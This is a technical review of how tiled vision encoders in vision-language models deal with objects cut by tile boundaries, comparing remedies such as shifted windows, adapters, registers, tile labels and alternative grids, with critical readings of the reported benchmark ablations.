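TextMonkey (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapts Monkey to reading documents. The paper gives the example of the word "Backup", which a tile boundary can split into "Back" and "up". TextMonkey's solution comes from the Swin Transformer, an earlier vision model that limits attention to square windows and shifts the windows from one layer to the next.

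In most of TextMonkey's attention layers, each 448-pixel tile is its own window, as in any tiled encoder. At intervals, the model shifts the grid of windows so that the new windows span the old boundaries, and patches attend to the other patches in their new window. The shift leaves partial windows at the edges of the picture. The model combines these into full-sized windows to save computation, and a mask stops patches from attending to areas that aren't next to them in the picture. The following layers return to the original tiles, where attention can spread the new information from the edge to the rest of the tile.

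Suppose a picture is 896 pixels wide, with a tile boundary at x = 448, and the windows shift by half a tile, as in Swin. One new window then runs from x = 224 to x = 672. A shop sign centred on the boundary lies in the middle of that window, so its halves can exchange information directly. The ends of a bus stretching from x = 100 to x = 800 never share a window, but they can influence each other over several layers. Liu and colleagues describe no change to the position codes, so the two halves of the sign probably still have codes from opposite edges of a tile.

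New connections between tiles could disrupt an encoder that already works well. To avoid this, the added module ends in two linear layers, and the second starts with all its weights at zero, so the encoder's features are unchanged when training begins. Zero initialization raised scores by 0.2 to 0.6 points compared with ordinary initialization.

The main ablation, a test that adds or removes one component at a time, used 896 by 896 pixel images, each divided into four tiles.

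| Version | SROIE (receipts) | DocVQA (documents) | TextVQA (text in photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tiles | 45.9 | 62.6 | 62.4 |
| With shifted windows | 46.0 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| With shifted windows and token compression | 47.0 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the shifted windows "partially compensate" for the breaks between tiles. The pattern of gains doesn't fit this explanation especially well. Receipts contain many totals and dates that a single cut can ruin, yet the score on receipts rose by only 0.1 points.

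Even with shifted windows, enlarging the images to 1,344 pixels on a side, which makes nine tiles, lowered the DocVQA score from 64.1 to 54.9. Compressing the result to 1,024 tokens raised the score to 64.5, which suggests that the drop came more from the number of tokens given to the language model than from the additional cuts.

### The SliceRestore adapter in HiRes-LLaVA

A shifted window connects only areas that are close together. HiRes-LLaVA's SliceRestore adapter adds a connection across the whole picture. It works alongside the self-attention in layers 19 to 22 of a 24-layer CLIP encoder, so the tiles stay separate for the first 18 layers. Each adapter works in three steps:

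1. It puts the features of all the tiles back in their original places, which gives one map F of the whole picture.
2. It computes a new map from F in two ways, one local and one global, and adds the results.
3. It cuts the new map along the old boundaries and adds each piece to the output of that tile's own self-attention.

The formula for the second step is

$$\overline{F} = \text{DWConv}_{3\times 3}(F) + \text{Up}\big(\text{SelfAttn}(\text{Down}(F))\big)$$

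The first term is a depth-wise convolution. For each feature separately, it computes a weighted sum over a patch and its eight neighbours, so a patch at the edge of one tile receives information from patches in the next. The second term shrinks the map, lets every position attend to every other, and enlarges the result to the original size. Shrinking the map limits the computation needed for attention. For example, halving each side reduces the number of pairs of positions to a sixteenth.

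The convolution and the global term probably help with different objects. The convolution reaches only one patch (14 pixels) past the boundary in each adapter, but it works at full detail, which suits a digit cut down the middle. The global term can connect the two ends of a bus, though the shrunken map may have lost the strokes of small print. Its attention also uses position codes that run across the whole picture, unlike the encoder's own.

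*HiRes-LLaVA* tests the adapter on four benchmarks that involve reading text in documents, charts and photographs. Every version in the table compresses its tokens the same way.

| Version | TextVQA | ChartQA | DocVQA | InfoVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tiles | 60.0 | 56.2 | 58.0 | 37.4 | 52.9 |
| With the adapter | 61.5 | 56.9 | 57.6 | 38.4 | 53.6 |
| With the adapter and separators | 61.8 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 41.4 | 55.4 |

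The adapter raised the average by 0.7 points and slightly lowered the score on DocVQA. Adding the separators raised the average by another 1.8 points. The separators are learned tokens in the language model's input that mark the break between the thumbnail and the tiles, the breaks between tiles, and the end of each row. They pass no information between tiles in the encoder. Marking the layout therefore helped more than restoring features with the adapter, at least on these benchmarks.

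However, the researchers didn't test separators without the adapter. The adapter was redundant if separators alone would also have reached 55.4, but it contributed 2.4 points to the final model if they would have reached only 53. In that case, perhaps the language model could use the restored features only when separators marked which tiles were side by side. Each version also has only one score, so a difference of 0.7 could be partly due to chance.

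### Registers that connect the tiles in FALCON

*FALCON* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) carries information between tiles with registers, which are learned vectors that enter the encoder together with the patches but don't represent any particular place in the picture. It adds 64 registers to the 576 patches of each 384-pixel tile. After encoding, it passes only the registers to the language model, reducing the number of visual tokens by a factor of nine.

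Suppose a boundary cuts a dog in half. In each layer, the patches and registers of a tile first attend to one another, and the left tile's registers collect information about the front of the dog. The model then gathers the registers R from all the tiles and lets them attend to each other:

$$\overline{R} = R + \text{SelfAttn}(R)$$

The right tile's registers can now contain information about the front of the dog. In the next layer, the right tile's patches can attend to these registers and use that information to represent the hind legs. With 16 tiles, attention between registers covers about a million pairs, compared with 85 million if all the patches attended to each other.

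The drawback is that the tiles exchange only summaries. There is one register for every nine patches, and the model has to learn what to record in each register. "A dog's head touches the right edge" should be easy to pass on, but the exact curve of half a letter may be harder. Every tile's registers also start from the same 64 vectors, and nothing in the formula marks which tile a register came from.

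Zhang and colleagues compared this design with separate tiles and with TextMonkey's shifted windows on three benchmarks. V\* has questions about fine details and spatial relations in large photographs, MME-RealWorld covers practical high-resolution tasks, and POPE tests whether models report objects that aren't there.

| Connection between tiles | V\* | MME-RealWorld, perception | MME-RealWorld, reasoning | POPE |
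|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 38.2 | 35.6 | 85.7 |
| Shifted windows | 60.2 | 41.0 | 38.1 | 86.4 |
| Attention between registers | 61.3 | 42.1 | 39.0 | 87.3 |

These gains are much larger than those in the TextMonkey and HiRes-LLaVA ablations. V\* has only 191 questions, so the scores correspond to 98, 115 and 117 correct answers. Both kinds of connection clearly beat separate tiles, but they differ from each other by only two questions. Registers also score about one point higher on the larger MME-RealWorld benchmark.

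The training procedure may account for part of the improvement. In the final stage, the researchers froze the original encoder and trained the new attention between registers, which they had added to each of its 24 layers. An attention layer of this encoder's width has about 4 million weights, so the additions total roughly 100 million. If the version without this attention had the same frozen encoder, its encoder could not adapt to high-resolution pictures during this stage.

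Zhang and colleagues also compare attention maps with and without the new layers. A register's attention breaks off at tile boundaries when the layers are missing, and adding them makes it continue smoothly across. The maps are good evidence that information crosses the boundaries, but they don't show whether the model recognises objects split across tiles any better.

### A second encoder for the whole picture

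Another design brings in context from outside the tiled encoder. In the hybrid encoder that Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *FILA*, describe, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt processes the whole picture while CLIP processes the tiles. At four points in CLIP's layers, the model cuts ConvNeXt's feature map to match the tiles and mixes each piece into the corresponding tile's features:

$$F' = F + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot \text{MLP}(F \oplus G)$$

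F is the tile's features, G is the matching piece of ConvNeXt's map, ⊕ joins the two, and the MLP is a small network that reduces the result to the original size. The gate α starts at zero for the same reason as TextMonkey's zero weights. ConvNeXt computes the features near a tile boundary from pixels on both sides, although the tiles never exchange information directly.

| Version | TextVQA | InfoVQA | MME |
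|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles only | 71.4 | 46.7 | 2,000 |
| ConvNeXt features joined after CLIP's last layer | 71.0 | 50.0 | 1,989 |
| ConvNeXt features mixed in at four points | 74.6 | 54.4 | 2,006 |

The middle row is a useful control because that version has the second encoder but receives its features only after CLIP has encoded the tiles. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation happens during encoding and is hard to repair afterwards. The results suggest that mixing features early is better. But ConvNeXt also works on a larger version of the picture, up to 1,536 pixels on a side compared with 672 for the tiled picture, so each tile receives finer detail as well as context from its neighbours. Running ConvNeXt on each tile separately, at the same resolution, would show how much the context contributes.

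### Labelling the tiles for the language model

HiRes-LLaVA's separators are one of several ways to tell the language model how the tiles fit together. LLaVA-UHD puts a comma between tiles in the same row and a newline between rows. Xu and colleagues report lower scores on all six benchmarks without this punctuation, but it is unclear which model they removed it from. According to the text, it was LLaVA-UHD, which needs 14.6 trillion operations for an image of the largest size. But the version without punctuation needs 80.07 trillion, and removing a few tokens can't add that much computation. The baseline was more likely a variant with a fixed 2 by 2 grid and a different projector, which needs 80.10 trillion. The version without punctuation scored 1.0 points lower on average than this variant and 1.9 points lower than the full LLaVA-UHD.

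*NVLM* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which presents a family of models from NVIDIA, provides a cleaner comparison. The models cut each picture into up to six tiles, with a short text label before each tile's tokens. The paper tests three kinds of label: the tile's number in the sequence, its column and row, and the coordinates of its corners. The version without labels arranges the tiles' tokens as InternVL 1.5 does.

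| Input | DocVQA | ChartQA | OCRBench | TextVQA | MMMU (university-level questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture at 448 × 448 | 52.9 | 64.8 | 622 | 78.2 | 50.9 |
| Tiles without labels | 80.2 | 76.1 | 728 | 78.4 | 50.0 |
| Tiles numbered in sequence | 87.4 | 81.1 | 806 | 79.9 | 52.0 |
| Tiles labelled by column and row | 86.7 | 81.1 | 787 | 79.4 | 51.1 |
| Tiles labelled by corner coordinates | 86.7 | 80.8 | 791 | 79.7 | 50.3 |

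Numbering the tiles in NVLM raised its DocVQA score by 7.2 points, about ten times the average gain from HiRes-LLaVA's adapter, although the models and training differ. NVLM's encoder is frozen throughout training and processes each tile separately, so the tile numbers can't have changed its output. The gain must come from the rest of the model making better use of the same features. A second NVLM design, in which the language model receives the tiles through separate attention layers, had a similar DocVQA gain, from 75.4 to 80.9.

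Plain numbers did best, which is surprising because they don't distinguish a grid of two columns and three rows from one of three columns and two rows. Coordinates should have helped most if the labels worked mainly by describing the layout. Dai and colleagues suggest that simple numbers generalise better to new pictures. The labels may also help by marking where each tile begins, so that the language model doesn't treat the end of one tile and the start of the next as continuous text. The three kinds of label differ by less than a point on DocVQA, so their ranking matters less than the gap between having labels and having none.

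### Whether the gains come from repaired objects

NVLM's result makes gains on document benchmarks harder to interpret. If a model can gain seven points on DocVQA without changing the encoder's features, a gain of one or two points from a new encoder module isn't strong evidence that the module repaired split objects. Many questions about documents require the model to match a label in one tile with a value in another, even when no tile boundary cuts through either.

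The benchmarks also don't record which answers lie on a boundary. *HiRes-LLaVA* introduced EntityGrid-QA for this reason, but its ablation of the adapter uses only ordinary benchmarks. Comparing the model with and without the adapter on EntityGrid-QA would have been a more direct test, because both versions would share the same training data and probably have much the same position bias.

However, a small average gain could reflect a large improvement on the answers that tile boundaries cut. HiRes-LLaVA's adapter raised the average by 0.7 points. If boundaries cut one answer in ten, a 7-point gain in accuracy on those answers, with no change on the others, would produce the same average gain.

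FALCON's gain on V\*, by contrast, is almost too large to come from repaired objects. V\* asks mostly about small things. For a target that takes up 2% of the picture's width and height, the formula in the first section gives a 12% chance of a cut in a 4 by 4 grid. For repairs alone to add 10 points, nearly every question with a cut target would have to be answered wrongly without the registers and correctly with them. Questions about two objects involve more cuts, but much of the gain seems more likely to come from general context, such as information from other tiles that a grey tile is part of a road.

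Two more measurements would help settle this. The first is to test the new module with its connections between tiles blocked. In FALCON, the registers would attend only to registers from the same tile. In HiRes-LLaVA, the convolution and the global attention would stop at each tile boundary. This version would have the same number of weights and the same training as the full model, so any difference between the two would come from the exchange itself.

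The second would divide the benchmark questions by whether a tile boundary crosses the answer in the image. Text-recognition software can locate most written answers, and the image's size determines the grid's position. Accuracy should rise more for cut answers than for whole ones if the exchange repairs cut objects, but by similar amounts for both if it mainly supplies context. A binding probe on patches either side of a boundary could then show whether the encoder's features had changed as expected.

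Zhu and colleagues came closest to such a test. They shifted pictures from document and photograph benchmarks so that the answer fell on a tile boundary. In one comparison, LLaVA-NeXT answered correctly when the answer was inside a tile but failed after a slight shift moved it onto the boundary. In another, a boundary split the number 12 and LLaVA-NeXT read it as 1, while the model with the hybrid encoder read it correctly. These examples are good evidence that cuts cause some errors and that better encoding can prevent them. But the researchers chose them as illustrations and give no success rates, so the examples don't show how often either happens.

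### Connections between tiles in later models

These modules don't seem to have become standard. In late 2025, Thirukovalluru and colleagues described a typical tiled encoder without mentioning any connections between tiles. *LLaVA-UHD v3* also mentions none in its description of tiled encoding. In September 2026, *TestHallVQA* still said that the language model had to work out the relations between tiles "from scratch".

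Developers who want different parts of an image to interact in the encoder can now encode the whole image instead of tiling it. *MultiModal Code-Switching* (2026) presents this as the other prominent approach to large images, alongside tiling, and tests its training method on the Qwen2.5-VL encoder, which encodes whole images. In the LLaVA-UHD series, Xu and colleagues planned in 2024 to build efficient connections between tiles, but the third paper switched to whole-image encoding.

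*LLaVA-UHD v4* suggests another reason why such connections haven't spread. In its tests, whole-image encoding did no better than tiling, even though it allows far more exchange than any adapter. If whole-image encoding doesn't improve the scores that developers usually compare, they have little reason to add a module that provides less exchange. Tile labels, by contrast, add only a few tokens and require no change to the encoder.

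This evidence comes from papers on common designs, so individual models may differ. Companies seldom publish the details of their vision encoders, so a closed model could exchange information between tiles without outsiders knowing.

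## Choosing where to cut in Mini-Monkey, ENCORE and VisLens

A third remedy changes where the tile boundaries fall and keeps the encoder as it is. It needs no new weights, so researchers can try it on a model that is already trained. But a good cut depends on where the objects are, and the model has to choose its tiles before it encodes the image.

### Cutting around objects in LVLM-Count

The most direct solution is to find the objects first and cut between them. *LVLM-Count* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Ghofrani and Fountoulakis, 2024) does this for counting. Its method uses a detector and a segmentation model to outline the objects to be counted. It groups the outlines into clusters across the width of the picture and places a cut between neighbouring clusters. A path-finding algorithm then bends each cut where needed to avoid the outlines. A vision-language model counts the objects in each piece,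 and the method adds up the counts.

The table shows GPT-4o's average error on FSC-147, a set of photographs with an average of 56 objects each.

| How GPT-4o receives the picture | Average counting error |
|---|---|
| Whole | 25.6 |
| Divided by evenly spaced straight lines | 33.0 |
| Divided around the objects | 19.2 |
| Cropped to the relevant area, then divided around the objects | 17.9 |

Straight cuts made without regard to the objects increased GPT-4o's counting error, while cuts that avoided the objects reduced it. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o counting fragments as separate objects. The comparison is unusually direct because the same model counts pieces of the same pictures. But the pieces may also differ in number and size, and an average error doesn't show whether the counts were too high. If double counting explains the whole 13.9 gap in average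 error, the straight cuts must have split about a quarter of the objects in a typical picture.

The harm is probably greater here than in a tiled model, where the language model receives all the tiles together, usually with a thumbnail. GPT-4o counts each piece in a separate query, so it can't tell that half an egg continues in the next piece.

The full method also lowered Gemma 3 27B's error from 30.6 to 20.3 and Qwen2-VL-72B's from 34.2 to 22.3. Simply counting the outlines gave an error of 44.1, so the improvement can't come from the segmentation model alone.

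A general-purpose model can't easily work this way, because its encoder needs rectangular tiles and running two extra models on every picture takes time. Mini-Monkey cuts each picture twice, in different places, so it doesn't have to find the objects.

### A second grid in Mini-Monkey

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mini-Monkey*, adapt InternVL2-2B, a small model that normally uses one grid and a thumbnail. Mini-Monkey receives a detailed grid of 8 to 24 tiles, a coarser grid of 3 to 8 tiles, and the thumbnail. The detailed grid is the one whose aspect ratio is closest to the picture's. For the coarser grid, the model first rules out candidates whose boundaries would all repeat those of the detailed grid, and then picks the closest aspect ratio from the rest. If the detailed grid has D columns and the coarser grid has A, the rule is

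$$D \neq kA \ \text{ for every whole number } k, \text{ unless } A = 1$$

The same rule applies to rows. The exception is there because a grid with one column has no vertical boundary to repeat.

The 800 by 1,300 photograph of the shop sign gets a detailed grid of three columns and five rows, which leaves the sign whole. The coarser grid has two columns and three rows, like the grid in InternVL 1.5, and cuts the sign in half. If the sign were a third of the way across the picture, the detailed grid would cut it and the coarser grid would leave it whole.

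Some objects are still split in both grids. For example, a square picture can get a 3 by 3 grid and a 2 by 2 grid. An object centred a third of the way across and halfway down then crosses a vertical boundary of the 3 by 3 grid and the horizontal boundary of the 2 by 2 grid. The table gives the chance that a randomly placed object is split in both grids, using the same assumptions as the formula in the first section.

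| Fraction of width and height | Cut in the 3 × 3 grid | Cut in both grids |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 30% |

The second grid should therefore rescue most small objects, though at two thirds of the width and height they have in the detailed grid.

The rule works less well for other shapes. A picture three times as wide as it is tall gets a detailed grid of six columns and two rows, and a coarser grid of four columns and one row. The rule allows this because six is not a multiple of four, but both grids have a boundary down the middle. An ordinary photograph with a 3:2 ratio gets six columns and four rows. The rule then leaves only single rows and single columns as coarser grids, so the model would have to distort the photograph badly to fill one. The released software may handle such cases differently from the published formula.

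The second grid also adds many tokens. Mini-Monkey uses 22 tiles and 5,632 tokens for the photograph of the shop sign, compared with 7 tiles and 1,792 tokens under InternVL 1.5's rule. An optional step discards some tokens from the detailed grid. It uses the first two layers of the language model to measure how strongly the coarser grid, the thumbnail and the question attend to each detailed token, and keeps the tokens with the highest average attention.

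With half of the tokens removed in this way, the model scored 74.7 on TextVQA and 794 on OCRBench, compared with 76.0 and 806 without compression. Removing half at random lowered the scores to 63.5 and 503. The compressed model still did better than InternVL2-2B, which scored 73.4 and 784.

Huang and colleagues also added the second grid to models of other sizes and families.

| Model | TextVQA, original | TextVQA, with second grid | OCRBench, original | OCRBench, with second grid |
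|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 65.3 | 66.2 | 577 | 600 |
| InternVL2-1B | 70.5 | 72.3 | 754 | 772 |
| InternVL2-2B | 73.4 | 76.0 | 784 | 806 |
| MiniCPM-V-2 2.8B | 74.1 | 76.0 | 605 | 627 |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.4 | 79.3 | 794 | 809 |

All five models improved on both benchmarks. A stronger model, MiniCPM-V-2.6 8B, gained 6 points on OCRBench and 1.6 on InfoVQA but lost 0.3 on both TextVQA and DocVQA.

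Fine-tuning explains only a small part of the gain for InternVL2-2B. The second grid raised the model's scores to 75.2 and 800 without any training, while fine-tuning without the second grid left them at 73.3 and 787.

### Evidence for the "semantic sawtooth effect"

Huang and colleagues call the harm from cutting objects the semantic sawtooth effect. In their account, a fragment can resemble something else, as when a crop of a guinea pig's nose looks like a monkey. A cut can also change a word's meaning, as when it splits "breakdown" into "break" and "down".

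Mini-Monkey's only direct evidence for the effect is one example. The question asks which words appear below "to children" on a poster, and a tile boundary runs through "classrooms" and "school". InternVL2-2B answered with text from another part of the poster, while Mini-Monkey gave the right words. The rest of the evidence is benchmark gains. Unlike EntityGrid-QA, the paper does not compare scores on cut and whole objects.

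The claim that the effect is stronger in small models is based on the same example, which the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2 answered correctly. The benchmark results give this claim little support, since the second grid added 1.8 points on TextVQA for the 1-billion-parameter InternVL2, 2.6 for the 2-billion version and 1.9 for the 8-billion version.

Mini-Monkey gained only 0.3 points on ChartQA. Huang and colleagues explain this by saying that cropping affects the benchmark's small images less, but InternVL's grid rule usually cuts a small chart into as many tiles as a large one. A small chart does have less fine detail to recover, so the weak result fits better with the idea that Mini-Monkey's extra tiles help by showing more detail.

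Two ablations test whether any extra tiles would have done as well.

| Input to InternVL2-2B | TextVQA | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail and coarser grid | 74.8 | 782 |
| Thumbnail and detailed grid | 74.6 | 785 |
| Thumbnail and both grids | 76.0 | 806 |
| Original scheme with 24 tiles | 74.4 | 783 |
| Original scheme with 48 tiles | 74.0 | 767 |

Two grids did better than either one alone, and using more tiles in the original scheme didn't produce the same gain, so the number of tiles is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But adding tiles to a single grid also enlarges the picture and adds boundaries, while a second grid shows every object again at another scale. The ablations therefore can't separate the benefit of moving the boundaries from the benefit of a second view.

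Overlapping the tiles lowered InternVL2-2B's scores to 70.6 and 758, although it helped Molmo. One possible reason is that Molmo was trained on overlapping tiles and InternVL2 was not. Huang and colleagues suspect instead that the duplicated content confuses the model, but this is less likely because Mini-Monkey's scores rose even though its two grids duplicate the entire picture.

### Choosing a grid by entropy in ENCORE

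Mini-Monkey chooses the same grids for a picture regardless of the question. *ENCORE* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which is built on InternVL3-2B, takes the question into account. It tries several candidate grids and measures how concentrated the match is between the question and the visual tokens. The idea is that a question about a dog should match a few tokens strongly if the dog is whole, and more tokens weakly if the grid has split it.

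Let sᵢ be the average dot product between visual token i and the tokens of the question. The model turns these scores into probabilities and computes their entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s_k/\tau)} \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

N is the number of visual tokens, and the temperature τ, which controls how sharply the probabilities favour high scores, is 1. H ranges from zero, when a single token has all the probability, to log N, when all tokens match equally well. ENCORE computes H from the first layer of the model, picks the grid with the lowest H, and adds its tiles to the original ones. This increases computation by 7.2% and response time by 10%.

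Sun and colleagues compared this method with other ways of cropping for the same model.

| Cropping method | TextVQA | OCRBench | RealWorldQA | CCBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3's default grid | 77.0 | 831 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| Fixed grid, as in Monkey | 76.9 | 825 | 63.6 | 73.5 |
| Method from InternVL-X | 77.2 | 827 | 63.9 | 74.8 |
| Mini-Monkey's method | 78.8 | 834 | 63.0 | 75.0 |
| ENCORE's lowest entropy | 79.1 | 837 | 65.1 | 75.3 |

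The same model scores higher or lower depending on the crops it receives. Mini-Monkey's method raised the score on TextVQA by 1.8 points but lowered it by 1.3 on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes. ENCORE's crops raised both scores. But the differences on RealWorldQA are small. With 765 questions, ENCORE's lead over the default grid is about six answers, and Mini-Monkey's loss is about ten. On TextVQA, which has 5,000 questions, ENCORE's lead is about 105 answers.

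ENCORE also has a training method that penalises high entropy. With both parts, the model reached 79.8 on TextVQA and 66.3 on RealWorldQA.

### Whether low entropy means a whole object

The entropy H depends on the list of probabilities and not on where the tokens lie, so it doesn't directly measure whether an object is whole. If twenty tokens match the word "dog" equally well, the entropy is the same whether they form one dog in one tile or two halves in different tiles. Cutting an object could still raise the entropy by weakening the match for some of its tokens, but the entropy stays the same if the cut doesn't change the match.

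H also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the question matches a tenth of the tokens equally and the rest not at all. H is then log 102.4, or about 4.63, in a grid of four InternVL tiles (1,024 tokens), and log 51.2, or about 3.94, in a grid of two. The match covers the same share of the picture in both grids, but choosing the lowest entropy favours the one with fewer tiles. Dividing H by log N would reduce this bias.

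Sun and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for the measure. For the first, they compared each grid's tiles with the region that contains the answer in VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs. Grids with lower entropy had a tile that matched this region more closely. However, the number of tiles could explain this, because grids with fewer tiles tend to have lower entropy, and their larger tiles also match the region better when the answer fills much of the photograph.

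Correct answers also had lower average entropy than incorrect ones on four benchmarks, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. But this comparison is between different questions, and a question about a large red bus is likely to have both a concentrated match and an easy answer. To show that the grid matters, the researchers would have to ask each question twice, using two grids with the same number of tiles, and check whether the model is right more often with the lower-entropy grid.

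### Adding equally many crops with the same boundaries

Mini-Monkey and ENCORE give the language model more tokens than the default grid does. A fair control would add the same number of crops without moving the tile boundaries.

One way to do this is to place a 672 by 672 pixel photograph on a blank 896 by 896 pixel canvas, which divides exactly into a 2 by 2 grid of 448-pixel tiles. If the photograph is in the top left corner, the tile boundaries cross it at x = 448 and y = 448. The model then receives a second canvas, also divided into four tiles.

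| Second canvas | Extra tiles | Boundaries in the second copy of the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None |
| Photograph in the top left corner again | 4 | x = 448 and y = 448 |
| Photograph in the bottom right corner | 4 | x = 224 and y = 224 |

The last two versions have the same number of tokens, the same scale and the same amount of blank space. They also have the same patches, because the shift is exactly 16 patches. If the version with moved boundaries does better, extra tokens can't be the reason.

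Moving the boundaries would still give the model a new encoding of every object, including those that were already whole. *Manager* (2025), a paper on combining features from different encoder layers, notes that grid lines can cut objects and describes multi-grid encoding as a kind of ensemble of the encoder. Two different encodings of the same object may be more reliable than one. Comparing the gains on objects that the first grid cuts with those on objects it leaves whole would help to separate this effect from the benefit of repairing cut objects, as it would for FALCON's registers.

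There is good evidence that crops can help even when they repair no cuts. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) tested Claude models on questions about small objects in large photographs. On the 304 of 601 questions where Claude could receive the photograph at full size, sending tiles still raised accuracy by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. The paper suggests that this is partly because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* compared tiles with whole pictures, using only objects that no tile border cut. Where its theory predicted a benefit, tiles did about as well or better in all 40 combinations of model and data, and clearly better in 33.

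Removing the background can help too. As *HiDe* (2025) masked more of the area around the relevant objects, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose steadily. Trimming the blank areas left by the mask raised it further. An extra crop that happens to show the right object with little around it could improve the answer for these reasons alone.

Classifying individual errors is a more direct way to check whether a method repairs cuts. *MRD* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this by hand for RAP, which divides a picture into crops and gives the model those most similar to the question. In some failures on V\*, RAP had kept only part of the object. The paper gives two figures for how often this happened, 8.9% and 10.7% of all questions. Scoring the crops at a second, larger scale reduced the share to 5.3%, and accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.8%.

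Each larger crop in this method exactly covers a block of smaller crops, so all its boundaries are also boundaries of smaller crops. Mini-Monkey's rule would exclude such a grid. The larger crops still help because they have fewer boundaries, and most objects that the small crops cut are whole in the larger ones. New boundary positions may therefore matter less than having some larger crops.

### One crop or several in VisLens

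Choosing crops based on the question creates another problem when the question involves two objects. A crop around each object shows both in detail but separates them, much as a tile boundary does. A single crop around both keeps them together but includes everything between them.

*VisLens* (He, Kim and Akata, 2026) compared these options using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which encodes whole images. VisLens first extracts the objects from the question, such as "baby carriage" and "cone". It then finds the matching parts of the picture with a version of the logit lens, which maps visual tokens to words. The model receives crops of those parts along with the original picture.

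| Input | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture only | 64.9 | 62.1 | 56.5 |
| With one crop per object | 74.3 | 70.6 | 65.1 |
| With one crop containing all the objects | 75.9 | 71.0 | 62.0 |

A joint crop did better on V\*, but separate crops did better on the 8K version of HR-Bench, which has very large pictures. He and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the objects. In V\*, the objects are often close enough for one crop to show how they are arranged without much background. In an 8K picture, two signs might be 4,000 pixels apart, so a joint crop has to be at least that wide, and each sign shrinks when the model resizes the crop.

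The explanation is plausible, but the advantage on V\* is only three questions out of 191. The comparison also gives only overall scores, although the two methods should differ mainly on questions about several objects. Sorting those questions by distance would test the explanation properly.

VisLens's own crops often cut through objects. In a test on small objects from COCO, the crop contained the whole object only 39% of the time and covered 64% of it on average, including cases where the method failed to find the object. Smaller crops also lowered the score on V\*, from 74.3% when each crop was limited to a fifth of the picture's area to 68.6% when it was limited to a tenth.

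VisLens helped models that tile images about as much as one that doesn't. On V\*, it added 8.4 points for LLaVA-OneVision and 10.0 for InternVL3, which both use tiles, and 9.4 for Qwen2.5-VL, which does not. If much of the benefit came from repairing cut objects, the two tiled models should have gained clearly more. Most of the gain probably comes from magnifying the objects and removing the background.

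He and colleagues also replaced their method of finding objects with SAM 3, a separate segmentation model. This added only 1.0 to 6.3 points, but SAM 3 often returned no crop, so the two versions didn't add the same number of crops.

The better choice between joint and separate crops could be different for a model that tiles images. Qwen2.5-VL encodes a joint crop in one piece, so its position codes relate the two objects directly. InternVL3 would split the same crop into tiles, and a new boundary could fall between the objects or through one of them.

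## What experiments on resolution measure when they use tiles

Papers often report that vision-language models score better when given higher-resolution images. In a model that uses tiles, higher resolution usually means a finer grid, which changes several things at once. A gain that researchers credit to sharper images may therefore come partly from another change, and the benefit of extra detail can hide the harm from splitting objects across tiles.

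### What a finer grid changes

Suppose a model with 448-pixel tiles and 256 visual tokens per tile receives a large square photograph and a question about an object that spans a tenth of the photograph's width and height.

| | 2 × 2 grid | 3 × 3 grid | 4 × 4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the object in the tiles | 90 pixels | 134 pixels | 179 pixels |
| Visual tokens, with thumbnail | 1,280 | 2,560 | 4,352 |
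| Tile boundaries | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Chance that a boundary cuts the object | 21% | 40% | 56% |
| Share of a tile's area that the object can fill | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| Thumbnail's share of the visual tokens | 20% | 10% | 6% |

With more tiles, an object gains pixels and tokens, which should help. It also fills more of its tile, so the encoder processes it with less background. But more boundaries cross the image, and the thumbnail, where the object is always whole, makes up a smaller share of the language model's input. The combined effect can help or hurt. In Sun and colleagues' comparison for ENCORE, Mini-Monkey's crops raised one model's score on TextVQA and lowered it on RealWorldQA.

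Even without tiles, a higher-resolution picture usually contains more detail and also produces more tokens. Jo, Jang and Mo (2026) separated these two effects in *Loud and Clear*, using questions about document pages. They first shrank each page to fix how much detail survived, then resized the result to set the number of tokens. Accuracy rose with more detail at a fixed number of tokens, and also with more tokens at a fixed level of detail, even though the model was then only seeing the same blurred page enlarged.

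Sending a larger picture doesn't always change the grid. *CARES* (2025), a paper on choosing a resolution for each question, notes that models with LLaVA-NeXT's AnyRes scheme use at most a 2 by 2 grid for square pictures. LLaVA-NeXT therefore encodes a square picture at 672 by 672 pixels whether the original is 700 or 7,000 pixels wide.

InternVL's grid depends mainly on a picture's shape, so its tile count stayed the same for most questions when Zhao and colleagues resized the pictures. For those questions, enlarging a picture added detail without changing the number of tokens or, almost certainly, the tile boundaries. In the Qwen models, which encode whole images, resizing changed both the detail and the number of tokens.

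This difference complicates the rule that Zhao and colleagues derived from 26 InternVL and Qwen models. They describe the share of wrong answers as

$$L(N,R) = e_{\infty} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

where N is the size of the language model, R is the number of visual tokens, and e∞ is the error that remains however large both become. A and B are fitted constants, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the error falls as N and R grow. For InternVL, β was typically larger than α, while for Qwen it was smaller. The researchers trace the difference between the families to their token counts, which barely change with picture size in InternVL.

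The formula has no term for detail. When a larger picture gives InternVL much more detail but hardly any more tokens, the fit attributes the whole gain to the few extra tokens. InternVL's high β therefore doesn't show that additional tokens help it especially much.

### Monkey's claim for resolution

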